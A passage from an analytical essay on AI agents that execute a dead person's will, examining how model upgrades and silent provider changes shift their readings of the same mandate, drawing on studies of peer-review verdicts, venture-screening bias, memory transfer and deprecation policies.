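The bigger problem is that capability and interpretation are hard to separate. When a successor approves more flats because it takes into account the passage about her own children's homes, its greater capability changes the answer. The protocol can stop anyone from editing the will, but it cannot allow better readings while excluding different ones. Hu and Long list "model drift against an unamendable constitution" as an open problem. One of their participants wanted an agent to retouch old and new photographs forever, explaining, "I don't want to look worse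 dead than I did alive", but the standard for what looks worse would change with every new image model.

### Whether memory can hold the agent together

*ERC-8181*, a rival draft standard, bases an agent's identity on its accumulated experience. On this view, the grandmother's agent would stay the same through an upgrade because the new model inherits its memory, although the new model has to interpret that memory as well as the will.

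Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, could use each other's stored memory. Each model stored 48 invented histories, then answered 160 questions about each, using either its own store or the other model's. When the store held facts in a fixed format (such as "project A, deadline, Friday"), swapping the writer changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. When it held summaries in the model's own words, the swap raised accuracy by 9.9 points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. Much of the problem arose when the models wrote their notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept about 86% of the evidence needed for the answers, and Llama's kept about 65%.

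The agent should therefore record amounts, dates and recipients in fixed fields. Reasons are harder to record this way, because a reason such as "Refused because a flat is not establishment" fits into a field, but the next model still has to decide whether it applies to a houseboat.

Memory can also preserve a bad reading after its cause has gone. Tallam gave an agent a cautious self-description, replaced it with a decisive one, and let the agent accumulate memories of users who rewarded speed. Its decisiveness score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment used one model family and five tasks, and another model did the scoring, so the exact figure means little. But the same thing could happen to an estate. A few years of refusals under model B would stay in the chain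 for model C to read, and the hash chain would guarantee only that the records were genuine.

### The drift policy

On the website, an AI interviewer helps each person draft the will. It asks what the agent may say, what it may spend money on, whom it may deal with, what it should remember and what should end it. It also asks for a "drift policy for future models", and Hu and Long leave its content to the person.

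The grandmother might write that the agent may adopt a new model only if that model reads the will as she meant it. This would achieve little, because a model has to interpret that condition too. In the protocol, the agent upgrades itself without a human manager's approval, so the old model would judge its successor, and the successor would then judge itself. A numerical test would leave less for the models to interpret.

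*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that companies suspend an AI agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, and reinstate it only after it passes validation. An estate could do the same, although a few weeks' delay might mean the grandchild loses the flat. The paper's next step is to discard the old baseline and build a new one, but an estate should keep the old one because the family needs the old agent's answers for comparison. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of requests, rerunning it at every update and counting how often the outcome changes. Someone should then inspect each request whose outcome changed.

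Suppose the policy lists 40 requests, and a named person puts each one to the old agent 100 times and to the new agent 100 times. If the approval rate for any request moves by 25 points or more, that person decides whether the upgrade goes ahead. If both agents would approve a request half the time, the difference between their measured rates has a standard deviation of √(0.5/100), or about 7 points. Chance alone would then trigger the rule in at most about one upgrade in sixty. With a threshold of 20 points, chance could trigger it in one upgrade in six.

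The 25-point rule would miss a real 25-point shift in a single request's approval rate about half the time, because the measured change is about as likely to fall below 25 points as above it. Running each request 400 times halves the noise, so the threshold can drop to 12 or 13 points with about the same rate of false alarms.

### What a rehearsal can show

The sandbox lets a living person talk to the agent as if they had already died, and watch it deal with scripted situations such as a grieving relative, an impersonator or an unforeseen request. In the next interview, the person revisits any clauses that failed. If the grandmother sees the agent refuse a request for a flat, she can add that a first home counts. Any later model that reads plain English competently should interpret that correctly, so the fix is likely to keep working after the current model is replaced.

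Clauses that pass are less certain. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of open models on questions with known answers. New versions usually score better on average, but they fail some questions their predecessors got right. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older model in each pair solved between 43 and 125, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those.

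Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs of these reversals. The old model's confidence explained only some of them, and less on harder tasks. Other signals helped on some tasks and with some pairs of models, but most require running the new model, which does not exist yet during the grandmother's rehearsal. A confident, correct answer from today's agent is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will answer in 2045.

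Repeated rehearsal may also fit the wording too closely to one model. The grandmother could keep adjusting a paragraph until today's agent does what she wants, without knowing whether the paragraph would affect another model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the same persona and memories improved Gemma's record by almost six points but had no measurable effect on the other two models. The grandmother would learn more by rehearsing with models from several providers. If they interpret the clause about the flat differently, it is loose enough for a successor to do the same, and she can still fix it. If they all agree, she has some reassurance, though today's models may share assumptions that later ones lack.

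She should also keep the answers she approved. They could supply the 40 requests for the drift policy, each with her own view attached.

### Ending the agent by a method in the will

After activation, no relative, court or company can overrule the agent. The will has to specify how the agent can be ended, for example by a set number of descendants signing together, by a court's certification, or by a community vote.

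If model B misreads the will and refuses the flat, the family can therefore either accept the refusal or shut down the whole agent. They can't correct its reading or send the request back to model A unless the drift policy provides for that. Some family members might gain from a shutdown, if the will then divides the remaining money.

Hu and Long recognise that a permanent will cannot be reformed if it starts to harm the living, whereas a human trustee can adapt old instructions to new circumstances and courts can modify a trust. Their example is Franz Kafka, who asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A faithful agent would have burned them, but Brod refused, which is why *The Trial* survives. Brod knew that he was disobeying and could defend his decision. A drifted agent might also have spared the manuscripts, but by accident, and it would have recorded its disobedience as compliance.

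If nobody ends the agent, it can run indefinitely. The spending cap protects its capital. When income falls, the will can reduce the agent's duties in steps, first to memorial tasks only, then to minimal upkeep of the archive, and finally to dormancy. Anyone can revive it by adding money. This arrangement suits a memorial better than a fund for grandchildren, who may need the capital while they are young.

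### Giving the agent a living owner

Hu and Fangting take almost the opposite approach in their companion paper, although Hu worked on both. They consider agents that are already trading on a blockchain when their owners die. Markets and social media keep shaping such an agent, and in Hu and Fangting's account, only the behaviour that keeps it solvent survives.

The paper gives three options: terminate the agent, free it, or let someone inherit it. Termination doesn't work on infrastructure built without an off switch, and nobody is accountable for a freed agent. The paper's fictional standard, dated 2035, therefore requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership. Most of the paper explores how people or agents could cheat such a system.

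Inheritance gives the agent an owner who can notice and correct drift, which the Afterlife protocol deliberately rules out. But the heir has their own purposes. If the grandchild's father inherits the agent, he could overrule a mistaken refusal of the flat, or he could direct the money towards his own business. A trust deed would give him less freedom than the owner of a trading agent has, but he would still influence how the agent reads the deed. Hu and Fangting leave open what remains of the original owner's purpose after generations of heirs and model upgrades. A change in an inherited agent's decisions could come from an heir or a model upgrade, and a family would need records of both to tell which.

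### Winding the agent down

The simplest protection against interpretive drift is to stop using the agent. In the OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now*, Heather Flanagan argues that digital identity systems should treat death as a standard event, with clear rules for delegating and revoking authority. *WAKE* (2026) proposes a way to wind down an AI agent. When the owner has been silent for too long, the agent tries to reach them, and a designated person confirms the death. The agent then becomes a caretaker that pauses discretionary work, keeps essential payments going for a grace period, delivers final messages and hands over what it knows. Finally, the owner's instructions determine whether the agent is archived, erased after its useful knowledge is extracted, or deleted entirely.

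There is a good case for having the agent act as a caretaker for only a few months. The principal's authority over it ends at death anyway, and in that time it may never be moved to a new model. It also makes few judgments that could drift, and the living regain control of decisions about their own lives. Stopping the agent abruptly would be worse, since bills might go unpaid and the family might lose passwords and the reasons behind past decisions.

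But a grandchild who is six when the grandmother dies may not ask for a deposit for twenty years, long after any grace period. A letter could still arrive on an eighteenth birthday, because *WAKE* allows time-locked messages and a date needs no interpretation. Someone has to judge what counts as "reasonable costs", though, and after a wind-down that would have to be a human trustee. The family would pay the trustee, who would interpret the clause in their own way and eventually need a successor too.

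The trustee would also depend on what the agent left behind. Extracting knowledge and erasing the rest protects privacy, but Goyal and Ray's results show that it risks losing information a later model needs. When they tried to repair one model's summaries for another using only the summaries, they did not recover 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original histories, they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions. If the agent's summary records only that the grandmother "supported education", and the conversation in which she talked about flats has been erased, the trustee cannot recover what she said.

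## Successive model versions applying the same written standard: the peer-review audit

Replacing the model made a difference of at most about three points on the clear rules Kang and colleagues tested. The change can be far larger when a standard calls for judgment. The clearest evidence comes from peer review, in which experts judge papers submitted to a conference. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference.

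The models wrote their reviews between 8 and 15 November 2026, before the conference had decided which papers to accept, so none could have learned the outcome in training. Each model received the text of a paper, without its authors' names, and the conference's review form. The form asks for strengths, weaknesses and a rating of 1 (clear rejection), 2 (weak rejection), 3 (weak acceptance) or 4 (clear acceptance). Guo's main measure is the accept share, the percentage of a model's reviews that give a 3 or a 4. For a dead principal's agent, the form would correspond to the mandate and each paper to a request.

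On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an accept share of 82%. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, which came out in September. It was 79% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8% for its successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Of the human reviews of the same papers, 31% were on the accept side.

Random variation between runs is far too small to explain these falls. When Guo re-ran the first and last Opus versions in the series, one paper switched between rejection and acceptance for each version. Three switched for Hydrogen and five for Flash. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, 15 of the 22 papers that Guo could compare moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. Guo then set a fall of 25 percentage points as the criterion for a further test on randomly chosen papers.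 On 183 of these papers, the share accepted fell by 52 points between the two Opus versions, from 62% to 10%. On 60 of them, it fell by 53 points between the two Gemini versions. Again, no paper moved from reject to accept.

Of eleven upgrades from one model generation to the next, five changed the accept share by 12 percentage points or less, and the other six lowered it by 25 to 71 points. The accept share for OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29% throughout.

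Elsewhere, some newer models have graded more leniently than their predecessors and others more strictly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 fewer than Sonnet 4.5. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), pairs of models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. A principal's family therefore can't assume the next model will be stricter.

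### Changing the prompt

An operator who saw approvals collapse after an upgrade would probably start by rewording the instructions. Guo tried three changes to the original prompt, which reminded the models that most submissions are not accepted and told them not to inflate or deflate their scores.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap on papers both reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
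| Without the reminder | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| With a stated 30% acceptance rate | 92% | 12% | 79 points |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 points |

Stating the acceptance rate widened the gap. The prompt instructed the models to give roughly the top 30% of submissions a 3 or a 4, but Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of the sample. Each model saw one paper at a time, so to follow the instruction it had to guess how that paper compared with thousands it had not seen. An agent would have the same difficulty with a clause telling it to grant "about a third of requests."

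The last row shows the effect of changing the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which has a long system prompt. Replacing that prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" lowered Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings.

An operator who tests an edit on the current model and finds no effect has learned little about how it would affect another model. An edit that is harmless in 2027 could matter after the next upgrade, when nobody remembers making it.

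It also becomes hard to say who caused a change. Suppose the operator shortens the system prompt and the provider replaces the model in the same week, and approvals fall from 82% to 12%. Counting the prompt change first attributes 25 points of the fall to the prompt and 45 to the model, while counting the model change first attributes all 70 to the model. Both calculations are correct, so in a dispute the operator and the provider could each present the one that suits them. A fair report would give the approval rate for all four combinations of model and prompt.

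Providers expect some of this drift. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned that the model takes instructions literally where earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, and it advised users to adjust their prompts. The accept share fell by 36 points with that release, though Guo's tests don't show whether literal reading was the reason. An operator can adjust the system prompt for a more literal model, but the grandmother is dead and can't rewrite her clause.

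### Exchanging critiques between versions

A stricter model may find more faults, or it may treat the same faults as more serious. To separate these possibilities, Guo stripped each Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 review of its scores and of every sentence that mentioned acceptance, rejection or a recommendation. Each version then rated both versions' critiques in a fresh session, first without seeing the paper and then with it. The accept shares for the 22 papers in the main sample were as follows.

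| Critique written by | Scorer sees the paper | Opus 4.6 as scorer | Opus 5.5 as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | No | 36% | 64% |
| Opus 5.5 | No | 0% | 7% |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | 64% | 36% |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 14% | 14% |

In the two rows without the paper, replacing the earlier critique with the later one lowers the accept share from 36% to 0% under the earlier scorer and from 64% to 7% under the later one. The critique term is the average of these falls, 47 points. Replacing the earlier scorer with the later one raises the share by 28 points on the earlier critiques and 7 on the later ones, so the scorer term is about +17.

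The verdict term accounts for the rest of the gap. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers in its own reviews but only 36% when it saw just its own critiques, a difference of 46 points. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points, so the verdict term, which is the change between the two, is −39 points. The three terms add up to the full 68-point fall, apart from rounding.

| Versions compared | Papers | Scorer sees the paper | Critique | Scorer | Verdict | Whole gap |
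|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 79 | No | −35 | +14 | −30 | −51 |
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 22 | No | −47 | +17 | −39 | −68 |
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 22 | Yes | −36 | −14 | −18 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen | 24 | No | −51 | +1 | −21 | −71 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | No | −4 | 0 | −21 | −25 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | Yes | −21 | −12 | +9 | −25 |

For Opus and Gemini, much of the drift already appears in the list of strengths and weaknesses, before anyone turns that list into a rating. The acceptance rate of GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, was also 35 percentage points lower for the later Opus critiques than for the earlier ones. Tone explains only part of this gap, since 24 points remained after Guo had another model rewrite the critiques as neutral bullet points.

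The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Zhang and Yang's study had a similar result. In two of their three model families, most changes of a point or more came with a change in the defects the model cited.

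Opus 5.5 was the more generous scorer when it saw only the critique but the harsher one when it also saw the paper, so the scorer term changes sign. Perhaps a list of twelve faults looks short to a model that usually finds 27, until it can read the paper and find the rest. Whatever the reason, an executor shouldn't test a new agent by giving it only the old agent's notes on past requests, because the new agent might look lenient in that test and then refuse more requests when it sees the full applications.

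The exchange also suggests that letting the new model study each request while the old model makes the final decision would do little to prevent drift. With the paper in view, Opus 4.6 accepted 64% of papers when it read its own critiques but only 14% when it read those of Opus 5.5, the same rate as Opus 5.5. A human trustee who relies on an AI adviser might be influenced in the same way, although no humans scored the critiques. The old adviser might have said that the deposit was large for the size of the fund. The new one might add that the grandchild's job is temporary, that nobody has surveyed the flat and that a cousin received less. All of this could be true even if the grandmother might not have cared about any of it.

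More background information may not help either. Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same neutral facts about each proposal. This hardly narrowed the gap between the versions' scores, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

### A moved threshold or a changed ranking

If the new agent has the same order of preference as the old one but demands more before it pays, moving its threshold back will restore the old decisions. That won't work if it prefers different requests. Zhang and Yang express the difference in a formula for the score that a model gives:

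score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Here *z* is a list of assessments on separate criteria. For a request to the trust, these might be how far the payment would help the grandchild become independent, how much it costs and how good the evidence is. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* is a general leaning towards high or low scores, and *g* converts the total into the score the model reports. If only *b* changes, all the scores rise or fall together and the requests stay in the same order. If *w* changes, some requests overtake others. If *g* becomes flat, nearly all requests get the same score.

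Guo asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 further papers, the resulting rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The shares of those papers that they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. So the two versions largely agreed about which papers were better but disagreed about how many were good enough to accept.

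The versions did not agree completely, however. Two runs of Opus 4.6 correlated at 0.94 and two runs of Opus 5.5 at 0.87. If the versions had the same underlying ranking and differed only by noise, their correlation should be about √(0.94 × 0.87), or 0.90. The measured correlation was 0.73, which suggests that the ranking changed as well. This comparison is rough because the re-runs used the main sample and the 0.73 came from a different one, but the median correlation between Opus versions on the main sample was still only 0.77. A tester should measure the noise separately for each version, since *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that it differed between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

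A later model version can pass fewer papers under the same written standard by raising its cut-off or by placing the papers lower. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while Opus 5.5 gave a 3 only to those it placed above the 52nd. Gemini's cut-off hardly moved, from the 60th percentile to the 62nd, but the later version placed the papers at a median of 56.5 instead of 75.

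Other upgrades have damaged the ranking itself. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could reconcile the two models' scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of Zhang and Yang's proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each, so an executor who read only the reasons would not have noticed the problem.

### One hundred requests and a fixed budget

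Suppose the operator invents 100 requests under the grandchild clause and gives them to two versions of the agent, which approve them at the rates in Guo's random sample. The old version approves 62 and the new one 10. If only the threshold has moved, the 10 are the requests the old version rated highest, and a lower threshold would bring back the other 52. If the ranking has changed too, a lower threshold would restore the number of approvals, but some would go to different requests.

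When approvals fall this far, few requests move from refusal to approval even if the ranking has changed. With a correlation of 0.73 and scores that follow a bell curve, fewer than one request in a hundred would be expected to do so. The absence of such moves here therefore doesn't show that the ranking is intact, and the operator has to compare the rankings directly.

Telling the agent how many requests to approve is unlikely to work, judging by Guo's prompt test, but the trustee could fix the number outside the model. If there is money for 30 of the 100 requests and the agent only ranks them, both versions produce 30 payments.

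Guo made a similar calculation by selecting the top 30% of papers according to each version's own percentiles. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. Two unrelated rankings would also agree on about 32. Each version selected 17 papers, and about 12 were the same. At that rate, about 22 of the 30 payments would go to the same requests under either version, and the other 8 would go to different ones.

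Some of those 8 would have changed even if the same model had been run again. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 27% of the top 30% changed between versions, but 18% changed between two runs of GPT-5.5. The disruption would probably be greater if the operator also changed provider. In the same study, swapping models between families changed 40% to 77% of the top 30%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026) had five models from three providers rank chatbots, and their agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

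A fixed budget would therefore limit the harm from a moved threshold if the trustee must spend it. A budget that only sets a maximum, like the spending cap in Hu and Long's protocol, restrains a lenient version but does not make a strict one spend more. With a limit of 30 payments, the old agent would make 30 and the new one would still make only 10.

A budget that must be spent also has problems. The grandmother's clause makes reasonableness the test for a cost, not how it ranks against a cousin's. In a year of weak requests, the trustee would have to pay for some poor ones, and in a good year, refuse some that the grandmother would have approved. Her grandchildren will also make their requests one at a time over decades, so there may never be a hundred to rank together. If the new agent failed as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, it would still produce 30 payments, chosen mostly by the tie-breaking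 rule.

A set of reference requests would suit a small family better. Guo recommends ranking a paper among others of known standing, because rankings change less between model versions than thresholds do. The grandmother could rank twenty invented requests and mark the last one she would pay for, and the agent would have to place each real request among them. A generally harsher model would also judge her examples more harshly, so much of the shift would cancel out. A model with different preferences could still rank the flat wrongly.

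The trustee could also reset the threshold after each upgrade, using cases people have already decided. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 human-scored essays, and it removed almost all of the 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. It was much less effective at correcting results for individual essays. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the adjustment. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed another 16%.

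### Whether the stricter version is wrong

Opus 5.5 may be the better reviewer. Its accept share on the main sample was 19 points below the human reviewers' share, while Opus 4.6's was 51 points above it, and most of the extra faults Opus 5.5 found were real. But it was no better at ranking those papers. Its percentiles correlated with the average human rating at 0.43, compared with 0.44 for Opus 4.6. It also rejected 7 of 12 award-winning papers that it did not recognise. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered tests of how well each version predicted them. An estate will never have such decisions to check against, so it can only use the grandmother's practice answers.

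In other tasks, newer versions have sometimes been less accurate. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the answers with human judgments. On one set of queries, exact agreement with the human judgments fell from 56% for GPT-4o Mini to 36% for GPT-5 Mini with a simple prompt, but rose from 39% to 45% with a prompt that broke the judgment into separate questions. Yu and colleagues found that overly strict interpretations of the criteria caused some of the lost correct answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

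Peer review differs from reading a trust in ways that could make the drift larger or smaller. A reviewer's job is to find faults, and a conference expects to reject most papers, while a trustee deals with a few people the grandmother wanted to help. The review form defines each rating, but nothing defines "established in life". Guo's models also gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a one-point shift was usually enough to turn acceptance into rejection.

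Even within peer review, the size of the drift depended on which papers were reviewed. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on the main sample but only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year's conference. Mistral-Small 3.2, which could barely tell research proposals apart, still distinguished good computer code from bad. An estate therefore can't use the audit's figures to estimate how much its own agent will drift.

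*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a task somewhat closer to a trustee's, giving 22 models moral dilemmas in which one option broke a rule. For most providers, newer releases tended to keep to the rule more firmly than older ones. But most models shifted towards breaking it when the scenario included emotional reasons, personal relationships or good consequences. A later agent might thus refuse a request for a year of travel more firmly than its predecessor when no reasons are given, but still approve it when a moving letter comes with it. An estate's test requests should include such letters.

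The model versions in Guo's audit had different names, so an executor would know when to run the tests. But a provider can also change a model without renaming it.

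## Changes made by the provider under the same model name: the venture-screening audit

A provider can keep a model's name while substituting another model or serving the same weights differently, for example with a new safety filter. Some providers offer dated versions that they intend to keep fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared answers that this version gave a year apart and also followed three other models that had taken the same test.

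In the test, each model acted as a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university, and replied whether it would invest and how many euros. Facchini combined 36 names, which varied in gender and origin, with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times using the same pitch, for 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, adding five pitches in the last run. The three runs totaled 248,400 calls.

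The prompt contains no clause to interpret, so the audit measures a model's leanings rather than its reading of a text. Those leanings still matter to an estate because an agent must rely on them to interpret a word like "reasonable".

### The same name a year later

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average than the others. A year later the gap was €12,966. Facchini expresses such gaps as an effect size:

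*d* = (average for elite founders − average for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts.

On this scale the preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its earlier size. Some other preferences changed more. In 2025 French names received more than white American ones (*d* = 0.30), but by 2026 that advantage had gone. The penalty for a British university shrank by 79%, and for a Chinese one by 60%.

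The evidence for any one of these changes is weak. The fall in the elite preference is statistically significant if each call is treated as a separate observation (*p* = 0.029, corrected for testing nine effects), but not under the stricter approach of treating each of the 36 names as one observation (*p* = 0.585). A joint test of all nine effects is significant even under the stricter approach (*p* = 0.005), so the overall pattern probably changed, though it isn't clear which part of it did. When Facchini ran the test again five weeks later, the elite preference was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

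Facchini can rule out a change in the question, because the prompt files from the two years are byte-for-byte identical. It is harder to confirm which model answered in 2025. Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI's servers returned with each reply that year, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is therefore the code that requested it.

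The cause is also unknown. The answers alone can't show whether OpenAI served the same model differently or replaced it. OpenAI tells developers that it may update its server configuration a few times a year, which could alter a fixed model's output, but Facchini found no document recording such a change to GPT-4.1 during that year.

A shift of €4,000 is small when the average investment is about €120,000. Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap rose much more, from about €37,000 to about €71,000 in five weeks, although its reported name and Facchini's settings stayed the same. The October run was odd because the first five rounds took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether Claude had changed for good or whether its answers normally vary this much. An executor who saw the same jump in payments for flats would be equally unsure.

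### What the successors did

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available to Facchini a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to access it. Facchini therefore tested their successors, and also compared GPT-4.1 with a newer OpenAI model on the same day.

| Original and successor | Elite gap, original | Elite gap, successor |
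|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Every model favoured the elite universities. Each successor's overall pattern of preferences differed from its predecessor's, but only DeepSeek's change in the elite gap remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons Facchini made. In three of the pairs, the models were tested a year apart, so the effect of replacing the model can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed at the provider during that year.

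DeepSeek's new model favored elite founders more in deciding whom to fund and less in deciding how much to invest. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it did invest, gave them about €30,000 more. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds. An executor who checks only whether the agent pays similar amounts to each grandchild could likewise miss a new tendency to refuse one grandchild altogether.

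The preference also appeared with pitches other than the language-learning one. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six businesses, from logistics software to second-hand children's clothes, and found a clear elite preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Within each of the other five models, the size of the preference varied between pitches, by a factor of up to 2.7.

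### Notice periods and a trust that lasts decades

Facchini also read six companies' promises to customers about model changes. The promised notice for generally available models ranged from none to six months.

| Company | Minimum notice promised | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
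| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: Facchini found only a removal date |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3½ months |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice promised in their own policies. OpenAI's policy says it can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but according to Facchini it gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. The promises appear in online documentation, which the provider can edit.

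Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. Its *Model deprecations* page now promises at least 60 days, while the 2024 edition promised at least six months for all but its oldest models. Anthropic sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the six-month promise, but in August 2025 it gave the model's users 76 days' notice. On 18 September 2026, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Google deprecated two of them on 2 November and arranged to send their traffic to newer models from 1 December.

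User protests may delay a model's retirement. OpenAI restored an older model, GPT-4o, to the ChatGPT app after some paying users said they preferred it and asked for more time to switch, but retired it from the app in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

These periods are short for a trust. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 13. Suppose a grandchild is six when the grandmother dies and asks for a deposit at 26. At those lifetimes, an agent that always moved to a brand-new model and kept it until retirement would have changed models between 11 and 18 times. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks before Google replaced it.

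An estate could also easily miss the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using the affected model. If the grandmother opened the account herself, the email may go to an inbox nobody reads. If the family makes only one request every two years, the provider may not count the estate as an active user.

Providers handle requests differently after the deadline. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the grandchild gets an error message and somebody has to deal with it. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini points out that Google disclosed this in its release notes but not in the model's replies. Redirecting requests is convenient for a shopping assistant, but an error would be safer for an estate, because an agent that keeps working through a replacement may refuse the flat before the executor knows about the change.

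OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-service platform will be unable to start new training. A family that had trained GPT-4.1 on the grandmother's letters to serve as trustee would lose that model on 14 January and could not use the platform to train its successor.

### Why an approval expires

Facchini explains the results with a theory of evidence anchoring. Under this theory, a test of a model remains good evidence only if it concerns the thing that has the tendency and if whoever relies on the test controls changes to that thing. The preference for elite universities belongs to a whole class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar records of investor behavior. It therefore outlasts any one model, but a measurement of it describes only one model on one date. When the provider changes or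 withdraws that model, the measurement is no longer good evidence, even though the preference persists and the old report looks as valid as before.

Suppose that in 2027 the grandmother tests her agent on practice requests. It approves deposits on flats about 70% of the time, which she thinks is right, and she signs a statement approving the agent. After her death, the executor is responsible for the agent's decisions, but the provider controls the model. In 2029 the provider replaces it, and the approval rate for flats falls to 45%. When the new model refuses the grandchild a deposit and the grandchild complains, the executor can still produce the grandmother's signed statement, even though she never saw that model. A family that doesn't know about the replacement may accept the statement.

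Some of what she learned would last longer. If every model she tried was more generous to grandchildren at famous universities, she could tell the agent to disregard the university's name. That instruction would still be useful after a model change, because the next model would probably have the same tendency. She would need to test the instruction, though. Facchini cites work by Tanlamai and colleagues in which an instruction to ignore discrimination-related content could widen a racial gap.

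How a trust's money is spent depends on the strength of the agent's tendencies as well as their direction. Two agents may both favor education over housing, but only the one with the weaker preference might pay for the flat. Models also don't share every tendency. In Guo's peer-review audit, leniency disappeared between one Claude version and another. A family can't tell from a single model which of its tendencies the next one will share.

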